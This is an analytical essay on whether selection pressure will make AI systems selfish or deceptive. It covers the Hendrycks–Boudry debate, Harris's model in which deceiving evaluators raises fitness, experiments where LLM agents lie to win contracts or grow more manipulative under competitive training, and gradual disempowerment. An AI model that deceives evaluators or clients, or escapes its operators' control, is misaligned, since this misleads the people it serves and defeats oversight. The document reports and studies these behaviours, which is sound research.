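They also argue that AI systems that design their own successors need not return to blind evolution, because they would plan their development, perhaps far better than people have ever planned anything. But dogs became docile because people chose which ones to breed. If AI systems chose their successors by their own criteria, the process could be completely directed and we would still have no reason to expect the successors to be docile towards us.

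### What competition makes breeders choose

Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix to his 2023 paper. He concedes that artificial selection can be powerful when there is one agent, free from competitive pressure and not yet part of people's lives. But in realistic cases, he thinks, people who are formally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so they seldom select what they would ideally want. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection", and the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters little.

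He adds that removing selfish traits might make an agent less competitive, and that other developers could keep selling selfish agents. By the time people discover a bad trait, they may also depend too heavily on the agents that have it to withdraw them, much as it is now too late to shut down the internet and rebuild it with better security. And training can't easily remove selfishness from an agent that can hide it selectively.

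Both sides appeal to Godfrey-Smith. Hendrycks quotes his remark that artificial selection "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself". Boudry and Friederich agree that the same abstract process describes both kinds of selection, but say that predicting the resulting traits requires knowing what the selector is looking for. They are surely right, because the Price equation applies equally to wolves and lapdogs, and we can't use it alone to predict which will be more aggressive.

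The point about competition is more serious. Suppose a manager would prefer a transparent agent but buys an opaque one because it's cheaper and her competitors already use it. Her choice reflects the market more than her own preference, so the fact that a human chose the agent doesn't show that humans got what they wanted.

However, the reply shows only that selection favours competitive agents. In terms of the Price equation, it establishes that fitness is mostly success in the market. The selection term increases selfishness only if selfish agents do better in that market than unselfish ones. Hendrycks includes musical genres and car designs among the things that evolve, and he notes that reliable or economical cars sell more. Fierce competition among carmakers has produced better cars. Unlike cars, AI agents could displace people, which would make selfishness in them more dangerous, but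 that doesn't show that buyers reward selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as an industry that grew safer under fierce competition. Passengers care about crashes, so an airline that neglects safety risks its reputation. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. They also cite nuclear power, which became one of the safest energy sources by expected deaths per unit of energy, even though critics had predicted that competition between providers would erode reactor safety.

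Both industries had strict regulation, and the philosophers claim only that competition need not erode safety where customers, regulators and courts all punish danger. They also acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate. A reactor fails in well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, while a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in a great many ways, and its makers often don't know how it works. To the point about makers' understanding, they reply that breeders worked without understanding genetics for most of history. But their own example shows the limits of this reply, since potato breeders have often unintentionally produced poisonous varieties when a dormant gene became active again.

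Aviation also differs from many AI markets in that customers who choose a dangerous airline risk their own lives. A firm that buys an agent willing to mislead suppliers or regulators keeps the profit while others bear most of the harm, and its customers may never find out. Nuclear power is a closer parallel because an accident harms people who never chose the reactor, and nuclear regulation had to be strict.

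Competition will therefore probably spread some harmful traits more readily than others. Buyers have a reason to want agents that serve them at other people's expense, so such agents will spread wherever the law is weak. Since buyers don't want to be deceived themselves, agents that deceive them will spread only if buyers can't detect the deception or if it comes with something they value more. Hendrycks's reply makes a reasonable case that competition will favor loyal but unscrupulous agents. It gives much less support to the claim that competition will favor agents that escape their operators' control, although much of the danger he describes comes from such agents.

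### The exchange in *PNAS*

The dispute continued in 2026, when Boudry replied to the April article on evolvable AI by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who had criticised the domestication analogy. His letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) and condenses his longer essay. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that the two sides agree on a lot. Both distinguish selection by people from selection in the wild, and both think selection in the wild is dangerous, but they disagree about how close AI is to it.

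The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves and a growing archive stores the results. The April article presents it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the system selects which agents produce offspring mainly by their scores on two sets of programming problems, which people chose. He is right that this is still breeding. But these people make far fewer decisions than a dog breeder does, because they choose the problems once and then let the process run.

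The April article also objects that the analogy assumes central control. When developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), hobbyists, companies and criminals can copy and modify it. It says this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs with no central programme. Many breeders with different tastes should pull AI in many directions, which makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over.

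That is a good answer for hobbyists, but it's weaker for competing firms, which all need profit even if their tastes differ. The April article describes a related risk, that platforms may select for engagement, and attackers for offensive ability, even if the original developer selected for docility. Boudry accepts that this could do real harm, as tobacco companies did when they made cigarettes more addictive, but attributes the harm to human intentions. The distinction makes little difference to the victims, but it matters to regulators because they can fine a company but not a blind evolutionary process.

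The hardest disagreement is over whether selecting AI systems for cognitive ability will make them harder to control. Boudry points out that developers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, and that these computers now far outplay the best humans but are no harder to control. However, playing chess well requires no knowledge of the people who run the program. Firms want agents that understand people, write software and work for long periods without supervision, and these abilities would also be useful for evading control. As Boudry insists, being able to evade control is different from having a motive to do so, but the chess example doesn't show that people would stay in control if AI systems developed such a motive.

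In their July reply, Müller and colleagues emphasize deception. They argue that a system that can deceive people and act in the world gains leverage over them, whether its ability to deceive evolved or arose in training. It could use that leverage to extend its abilities, possibly to the point of copying itself with heritable variation. A system produced by breeding could then escape the breeder's control.

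In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that language models' apparent deception isn't real deception. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread when the markings fool predators. He argues that a deployed language model is different because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. It has learned from text by people who sometimes deceive, so it produces deceptive text when the context calls for it, just as it writes declarations of undying love in a romance. He adds that people use the word "goal" for both the deep drives of evolved creatures and the narrow, temporary targets that people give to machines.

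The claim that models have no stake is too strong. In his earlier essay, Boudry says that pressure from companies, regulators and consumers has made AI systems obedient and helpful to the point of sycophancy. If users prefer a version that flatters them, and developers build on the version users prefer, then a model's success at telling people pleasant falsehoods affects whether it has successors. This is a weak version of the moth's feedback loop, run by breeders. Boudry is more convincing when he says that developers respond to deception by retraining their models. In the Price equation, the preference for flattery belongs in the selection term and much of the retraining in the transmission term, so the outcome depends on the relative size of the two terms.

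Boudry also rejects the appeal to the precautionary principle, because he thinks it accounts for the dangers of a new technology but not for what is lost by going without it. For example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, although COVID-19 itself caused far more of them. However, he accepts a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks, which are the kind that worry Müller and colleagues.

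Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and that they would be hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, and docile AI systems could help hunt down the feral ones. He acknowledges that our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction, but he thinks feral AI would be in a weaker position than they were because it would face intelligent opponents. That depends on the defenders' systems staying both capable and docile, which is part of the dispute.

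Boudry still endorses the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. The two sides disagree about how urgent the danger is and whether breeding can go badly wrong while people remain in charge of it. Verbal analogies with dogs, moths and viruses can't do much more to settle the second question.

### Cowen's challenge and Harris's model

The economist Tyler Cowen had complained about the lack of mathematics in April 2023, soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared. In his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% and asked to see the model behind such an extreme conclusion. He asked why no one should build one for AI, given how many models evolutionary biology and economics already have.

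Cowen wanted the analysis to consider that people, at least in the early days, will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. He doubted that this would favour ruthless agents, since most of us don't look for ruthlessness when we hire an assistant. He also wanted it to consider that people can use contracts to give AI agents good incentives, as they do with each other. In standard economic theory, a contract can get the best possible result from an agent that is indifferent to risk. An agent that dislikes risk will do too little work, and if it did none, people would stop investing in it.

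Harris's model supplies much of the first ingredient. In it, people set fitness by allocating computing power, and the programs design their own successors. The possible programs form an infinite tree with a single root, and each program branches to the successors it might design. Since a successor can be very different from its parent, the model rules out any return to an earlier program, whereas in biology a later mutation can more or less reverse an earlier one.

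Let $y_n(t)$ be the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, $f_n$ its fitness, and $Q_{mn}$ the probability that its successor is program *m*. Then

$$y_m(t+1) = \sum_n Q_{mn}\, f_n\, y_n(t)$$

People set the $f$ values and the programs determine the $Q$ values.

Selection can only act on the designs that programs produce, so average fitness need not rise. Suppose every program designs exactly one kind of successor, and each successor is a little worse than its parent. People can cut a program's resources, but they have no better program to give them to, so fitness can fall to zero. A temporary fall might even be worthwhile if a worse design is a necessary step towards a much better one.

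A program's own fitness is therefore a poor guide to its long-run success. Harris uses a quantity called the lineage exponent instead. Start with one unit of program *n* and let $Z_n(s)$ be the total amount of its descendants after *s* generations. When the limit exists, the lineage exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

The lineage exponent is a lineage's average growth factor per generation over the very long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After three generations, B's lineage is ahead by 4 to 3, and after ten, by 512 to 3. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B. A breeder who looked only at the present generation would have preferred A.

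A descendant can't have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's exponent already includes the best that any of its branches will achieve. If all the exponents exist, a branch whose exponent falls below the root's may flourish for a while, but its share of the population eventually goes to zero.

Fitness does reach its maximum under a condition that Harris calls η-locking (eta-locking). Every program must have at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only locked copies. Fitness must also have a ceiling. If the ceiling is 10 and η is 10%, then once a program with a fitness of 9.9 appears, its locked copies multiply by 9.9 every generation. Unlocked programs as a group can multiply by at most 9, because at least a tenth of their offspring are locked. Locked copies of less fit programs also grow more slowly,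 so the locked copies near the ceiling take over. The same argument works for any level below the ceiling, so average fitness converges to the ceiling.

The condition is a bit like keeping an old version of a model so that a bad update can't destroy the developers' progress. A weaker condition, under which every program has some chance of producing an offspring at least as fit as itself, sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness can keep fluctuating. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of very unfit programs can keep appearing even with locking.

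Whether high fitness is desirable depends on the criteria people use to assign it. In one version of the model, Harris makes fitness the sum of two independently evolving parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the programs. With locking and a ceiling on fitness, selection drives both parts to their highest reachable values. Even a small gain from deception is enough for selection to favor it. Suppose two locked lineages each have a fitness of 10 from capability, and one gains another 0.1 by misleading its evaluators. That lineage grows 1% faster per generation, and after 500 generations it outnumbers the other by about 145 to one.

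Harris's model is a problem for anyone who finds the domestication analogy comforting. People control reproduction throughout the model, so the programs are fully domesticated by the usual criterion, yet deception still evolves. This requires no selfish motives at the start and no wish to survive, only that some programs happen to make a better impression than they deserve and get more computing power as a result. Cowen's first ingredient can therefore do harm as well as good, because breeding for what pleases people also rewards programs that only appear to have the qualities people like.

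But the model assumes a fixed fitness function, which means the evaluators never learn, whereas Boudry and Friederich rely on developers noticing deception and selecting against it. If evaluators caught every deceptive program and cut off its resources, deception would reduce fitness and, by the same mathematics, selection would favour honesty. If they caught only the clumsy ones, selection would favour programs that deceive without being caught, provided such programs can arise. We can't tell from the theorem which case is realistic, because that depends on how good the evaluators are.

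Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Programs might still learn to exploit flaws in the test, but they would gain nothing from fooling a human evaluator. But many things people want from an agent, such as honest advice, are hard to score without a person's judgement.

Harris's model lacks Cowen's other ingredient. Its programs receive computing power according to their fitness, but they don't sign contracts, weigh risks or decide how hard to work. They also can't communicate, form coalitions or borrow each other's code, though borrowing is one of the main ways AI development differs from textbook evolution. The model applies a single fitness function to the whole population and has no rival firms, so it can't be used to test Hendrycks's claim that competition forces breeders to choose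 agents they would rather not have.

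## What happens when AI agents are put under selection in experiments?

The dispute over evolving AI has relied mostly on analogies with animals and on theory such as Harris's model. Since 2024, researchers have also put language models into small simulated markets and contests to see how their behaviour changes. Many of these studies use the word "evolve", but they cover three different processes:

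- Population selection: some agents survive, or get copied, more often than others. No individual agent has to change.
- Self-rewriting: an agent reviews how it did and edits its own instructions.
- Competitive training: developers adjust a model's parameters so that it produces more of the kind of output that won.

Only population selection belongs in the selection term of the Price equation. Self-rewriting and training change the agent itself, so they belong in the transmission term.

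### A market that charged for thinking

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested population selection with almost everything else removed. Each market had 20 agents, which answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers over 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task.

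Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. If its balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and left the market. A new agent took its place, using a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The same model rewrote the prompt and was told only to vary the text.

One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged one unit for each token (roughly a word fragment) an agent produced. The average starting agent got 37% of its answers right and used about 310 tokens, so in either market it lost a little over 200 units a round and would go bankrupt after about five rounds. To break even, an agent had to get at least 80% of its answers right in the market with fines, or use no more than 100 tokens in the market that charged for them.

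A neutral condition had no money at all. In each round the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. This sets the selection term to zero on average, so any steady trend comes from the rewriting. The results are averages over ten runs of each condition:

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
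|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant, but ten runs are too few to rule out an effect from the rewriting. If rewriting does tend to make prompts more careful, selection in the token market overcame that tendency. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the neutral condition, and so did token use in the token market. Token use also rose in the market with fines, but it did not differ significantly from the neutral condition, so selection may not explain the rise.

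In the market with fines, one prompt that spread included the instruction "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, the prompts that spread included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

### Correlated traits

Agents used fewer tokens when tokens cost money, and their accuracy collapsed even though no rule in that market rewarded wrong answers. This happened because token use and accuracy are correlated traits, which tend to change together because they share an underlying cause. A language model that writes out its working uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and still 0.78 in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model and not from the markets. Similarly, breeders who selected chickens for fast growth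 often unintentionally got birds that had trouble walking.

The Price equation shows how this works. Let *u* be an agent's token use and *a* its accuracy, and suppose that relative fitness depends only on token use, falling by *b* for every extra token:

$$\frac{w}{\bar w} = 1 - b\,(u - \bar u)$$

The selection term for accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, a\right) = -b\,\mathrm{Cov}(u, a)$$

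Agents that used more tokens were more accurate, so the covariance on the right is positive and selection lowers accuracy.

None of this required an agent to scheme. Nobody told the agents, or the model that rewrote their prompts, how the market paid, that agents could go bankrupt, or how well the agents had done. The agents also had no memory of earlier rounds. Anyone who checked the answers would have noticed the problem at once, but an inspector looking for bad motives would have found only some odd instructions to keep quiet.

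Pilgrim and colleagues compare the agents in the token market, which collect payment for useless answers, with the selfish agents Hendrycks describes. The comparison holds only in his broadest sense of "selfish". No person lost anything in the experiment, and the buyer was a rule that paid in full even when nine answers in ten were wrong. Real customers would soon stop paying for arithmetic that unreliable, though they might keep paying for work they can't easily check, such as a legal opinion.

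The experiment also provides little evidence of how strong selection would be in a real market. It used one model and 20 agents at a time, and the agents never traded or set prices. The researchers liken it to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic scoring rule. They did not test a market that charged for both errors and tokens, which would be closer to what most firms face.

The result is still a reason to doubt that buyers' choices will keep agents safe. Asking a person for permission or checking for rare dangers also takes tokens and time. If firms select agents for low cost and don't measure these habits, the habits could disappear as accuracy did. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't measure caution.

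### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents bid against each other for contracts. Each of 50 scenarios gave two bidders private profiles listing their real abilities, costs and timelines. In one scenario, the cheaper bidder was too slow and the faster one was too expensive. A client, played by the model GPT-4o, chose between the bidders using only what they said. GPT-4o also served as an auditor that saw the private profiles and counted false claims. After a session, the agent under study reflected on why it had won or lost and rewrote its instructions once.

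The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the agents won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the rewriting and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of turns with a false claim also rose for every model. GPT-5's rose from 64% to 78%, while its win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

However, deception was already common before any rewriting, when each model told at least one falsehood in at least 84% of its sessions. The rewriting made existing deception more frequent, so it is misleading to say that deception emerged from it. Ying and colleagues also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace it, but a single rewrite by one agent can't test that claim.

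The win rates are hard to interpret too. The "before" figures match those for contests in which each bidder spoke once. In those contests neither bidder won more than 12% of the time, even though the client was told to name one of them the winner.

In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, the researchers gave some agents advice to win without lying. These agents could still do very well, and Gemini won every contract. But they made false claims in about 40% of their turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session than agents without the advice.

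Deceptive strategies transferred better to new contests. After learning in one scenario, Gemini and Qwen agents advised to deceive won every contract in nine others, while Qwen agents advised to be honest won 67%. This makes sense because an agent can make a false promise in any contest, but a real strength helps only if the client needs it. However, lying was about as profitable as it could be in this setup, because each contest ended when the client chose a bidder, so no bidder had to deliver the work or face the same client again.

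### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competitive training in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each subject, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, each with a different biography, read both and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each version.

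The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that the trained model did no better than the original. The harm figures are the percentages of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Harms before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
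| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging harmful behaviour: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Most harms increased, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But the relative figures in El and Zou's abstract make the increases look more dramatic than they are. The 188.6% rise in disinformation was an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's social media posts won more often after training but contained less disinformation.

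The simulated readers saw only the messages, so they couldn't penalise a claim that contradicted the product description. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention. Real buyers can check some claims, and El and Zou acknowledge that this might reduce the harm. They also tested one of the trained models on people, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that the model had learned to persuade people, but not that its false claims were the reason.

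In a repeat of the experiment with readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, but disinformation in elections did not rise, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So competition for an audience can make a model less honest, but which harms increase depends on the audience.

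### Pressure without selection

An agent's behaviour can also get worse without anyone removing, rewriting or retraining it. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose internet memes to post for upvotes. Agents that were told they had to hit a target to stay in the game chose harmful memes about 15 percentage points more often on average. This happened from the first round, so the agents weren't learning from losses.

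When agents competed in tournaments, the ethical ones finished higher overall, so these results don't show that competition selects for harmful agents. If the researchers had copied the winners, selection might have reduced the harm that the pressure caused. When three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they recommended harmful memes even more often, so they didn't need a stake of their own to favor them.

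A theoretical paper helps explain why it matters which process is at work. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare selection alone, selection with inherited learning, and a process in which agents also generate and test variants of themselves. In their model, each member of a lineage takes one of two actions, and only those whose action suits the coming conditions have offspring. If action A is the right one with probability *p*, the lineage grows fastest when a fraction *p* of its members choose A. If a fraction *f* choose it instead, the lineage loses this much logarithmic growth per generation:

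$$p \ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

When learning works well enough, agents that test their own variants adapt fastest and selection alone is slowest. But testing more variants doesn't help if the test has the wrong target. Suppose *p* is 70% and agents judge their variants by how close they come to 50%. Testing more variants gets them to 50% sooner, and while they stay there, their lineage's growth factor is about 8% below the best possible. Selection on actual results can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

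Selection corrects errors in this model because survival depends on getting things right, whereas in the token market it made the answers worse because agents had to be cheap to survive.

### Does selection favour cooperation?

Other experiments test whether selection makes agents exploit each other. An early one, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), had 12 agents take turns giving resources to one another. The recipient got twice what the donor gave up, so everyone gained if all were generous, but each agent did better in the short run by keeping its resources. After each of ten generations, the richer half survived and new agents drew on their strategies. Cooperation grew with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though only in three of five runs. It declined with GPT-4o and showed no reliable growth with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The experiment had no comparison without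 selection, so cooperation may have grown with Claude only because new agents tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they drew on.

Newer models often cooperate under selection too. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four models wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. Populations of 12 agents using cooperative, neutral or aggressive strategies then evolved until only one type remained. When the three types started in equal numbers and no moves were accidental, aggressive agents took over in at most 27% of runs, compared with 33% expected by chance. When 10% of moves went wrong by accident, they took over in up to 40%. With the same error rate and eight of the 12 agents aggressive at the start, they took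 over in 52% to 77% of runs. Chance would give 67% in that case, and only three of the 12 combinations of model and prompt exceeded it.

Large anonymous groups did much worse. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who told their AI assistants to act either selfishly or for the common good. Users tended to copy others who got better results. When the assistants played in groups of 64, selfish instructions spread to between 81% and 91% of users in the three games tested, and the groups achieved at most 23% of the possible gains from cooperation. Groups of four achieved between 57% and 91% of those gains.

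Group size matters partly because a small group may happen to contain only cooperators, who then do well enough for others to copy them. If half of all users are cooperators, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only cooperators, but almost no group of 64 will. The agents in this experiment also couldn't identify each other, so they couldn't punish individual cheats.

The rules of the game can even reverse the direction of selection. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play each other in four games, then simulated a population in which the higher-scoring models became more common. In games played once, with nothing to support cooperation, the models initially achieved 7% of the possible gains, and selection reduced that share to 2%. When they played repeatedly with the same partners, selection raised the share from 59% to 99%. With contracts that let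 players pay each other for cooperating, the share rose from 80% to almost 100%. This supports Cowen's suggestion that contracts could give AI agents good incentives, at least when someone enforces them.

All the players in these four studies were AI agents, so the results show how selection affects the way agents treat each other, not how they treat people. As Vallinder and Hughes point out, people wouldn't want agents from different firms to cooperate by fixing prices. Hendrycks also expected AI agents to have good reasons to cooperate with each other once they no longer gained much from cooperating with people.

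## How could humans lose their leverage if every AI does as it is told?

The agents in those experiments did harm through their own behaviour: they lied to win contracts, gave useless answers to save tokens or kept resources for themselves. The gradual-disempowerment account doesn't need any of that. Kulveit and colleagues build it from six claims:

1. Economies, states and other societal systems serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
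2. Two things keep them doing so: explicit alignment, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicit alignment, through the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
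5. The systems influence each other, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several systems drift at once, people could become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the extreme case unable to stay alive.

The argument rests mostly on the third claim, that explicit alignment partly depends on implicit alignment. A boycott is deliberate, for example, but it only hurts a company if the boycotters have money to spend, and most people get their money by working. Kulveit and colleagues say that people overlook implicit alignment because no society has ever been without it. For the same reason, nobody has observed what happens when it disappears, so the evidence has to come from partial cases.

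### Wages and spending

In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. The two figures overlap because the first measures income and the second measures spending. Kulveit and colleagues describe the labour share as remarkably stable for over a century. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, puts it mostly between 57% and 64% since the 1950s and expects AI to change it little.

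These figures come from an economy in which people mostly make things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because she earns money from her own work. If AI replaces human labour, people lose influence both as workers and as customers. At present, wages could cover at most six sevenths of consumer spending. If the labour share fell to 10% of GDP and consumer spending stayed at 70%, wages could cover at most one seventh. The rest would have to come from assets, government payments or debt.

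Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person decides what to calculate. AI could increasingly do both. Wages might not fall at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

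Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons to expect firms to adopt AI:

- Competitive pressure: firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that let AI make decisions about investments and suppliers.
- Scalability: a human expert needs years of training, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power.
- Governance gaps: employers of people have to follow rules on minimum wages and safety and pay social security contributions, and few such rules apply to AI.
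- Anticipatory disinvestment: firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which weakens human workers before AI can actually replace them.

If nobody earned wages, companies could still sell their products to one another. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood describe a possible later stage of the economy in which AI systems produce most of the value and also use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. For example, a steelmaker could sell to a company that builds power plants for a data-centre operator. Such an economy could grow quickly while producing very little for households.

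People might still be rich in that economy. Suppose it grows from 100 to 1,000 while the share that people control falls from all of it to a fifth. They now have 200, twice as much as before, but four fifths of spending follows other priorities. This is relative disempowerment, and owning capital might slow it but not prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

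Disempowerment becomes absolute if AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose people used to have 100 to spend, of which 40 went on necessities, and now have 200. If demand from AI firms makes necessities six times as expensive, the same necessities cost 240, and people can't afford them even if entertainment is almost free.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

Governments need money, people to carry out their orders, and a public that mostly complies without force. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood report that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states built schools and extended political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They think this helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

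Soldiers and police limit a government's power because they can refuse orders. If the government badly mistreats the population they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Civil servants have a weaker form of this power because they use their own judgement in applying the law.

Obedient AI would remove these limits. Kulveit and colleagues give this as one reason AI is attractive to governments, since AI officials that a government can control don't take bribes, build their own power base or object on grounds of conscience. So in this case, solving the technical problem of obedience makes the political problem worse, because the more reliably weapons and officials obey a ruler, the less the ruler has to worry about what anyone else wants.

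Relative disempowerment in the state might look like good government. Crime and petty corruption could fall, and public services could improve. People would still vote, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Protest would be much less effective if the state could predict and prevent unrest. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival and treat citizens as a nuisance or a threat, and nobody could understand its laws without an AI's help.

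### How far the oil comparison goes

Some states, which political scientists call rentier states, already depend less on their citizens because they are funded by oil. A government that sells oil has less need to tax people, and so less need to offer them a say in return. It can also use the money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* quotes Kulveit making this comparison and predicting that states which don't need their citizens are "less likely to be democratic".

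Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the comparison furthest in their essay *The Intelligence Curse*. They expect states to rely less on taxing people and more on taxing AI companies and their suppliers. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of state revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for ordinary countries' budgets to start resembling those of Norway and Saudi Arabia.

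The evidence on oil supports only part of the prediction. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark analysed 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. Autocracies that became more dependent on natural resources were less likely to become democratic, but dependence had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. They explain that democratic institutions let citizens control how leaders spend the money if those institutions exist before the money arrives. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy long before it found oil. These findings are fairly encouraging for today's democracies but discouraging for people living under autocrats.

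Researchers have also disputed whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resources to prevent democracy. Andersen and Ross, in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), reanalysed the data and found that this held only until the 1970s. After 1980, countries that produced little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries that produced at least $100 worth per person a year. Andersen and Ross think the change came when governments nationalised their oil industries, whose profits had until then gone mostly to a few foreign companies.

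If they are right, it matters a great deal who receives the income from AI. A country whose firms rent AI from abroad would lose taxes on wages without gaining anything like oil revenue. Its government would be poor, which is a different problem from being independent of its citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might have to bargain with them, because the companies, unlike an oilfield, could move abroad. Wiens and colleagues argue that rulers make concessions to people who can withhold their assets, which here would mean a few companies.

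In other respects, the comparison with oil probably understates the danger. Oil frees a government from taxing its people, but the government still needs soldiers, officials and some oil workers. Drago and Laine point out that AI and robots could replace all of them, and that AI won't run out as oil does, so governments would have less reason to develop the rest of the economy. Norway has remained a democracy while getting less than a third of its revenue from oil, but that is little evidence of what would happen to a democracy that no longer needed its citizens for anything.

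Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 deaths per thousand live births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. So people can keep some leverage after the state stops needing their taxes, as long as they can still threaten to revolt. AI surveillance and automated police could take away that ability too.

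### Ideas that can spread without people

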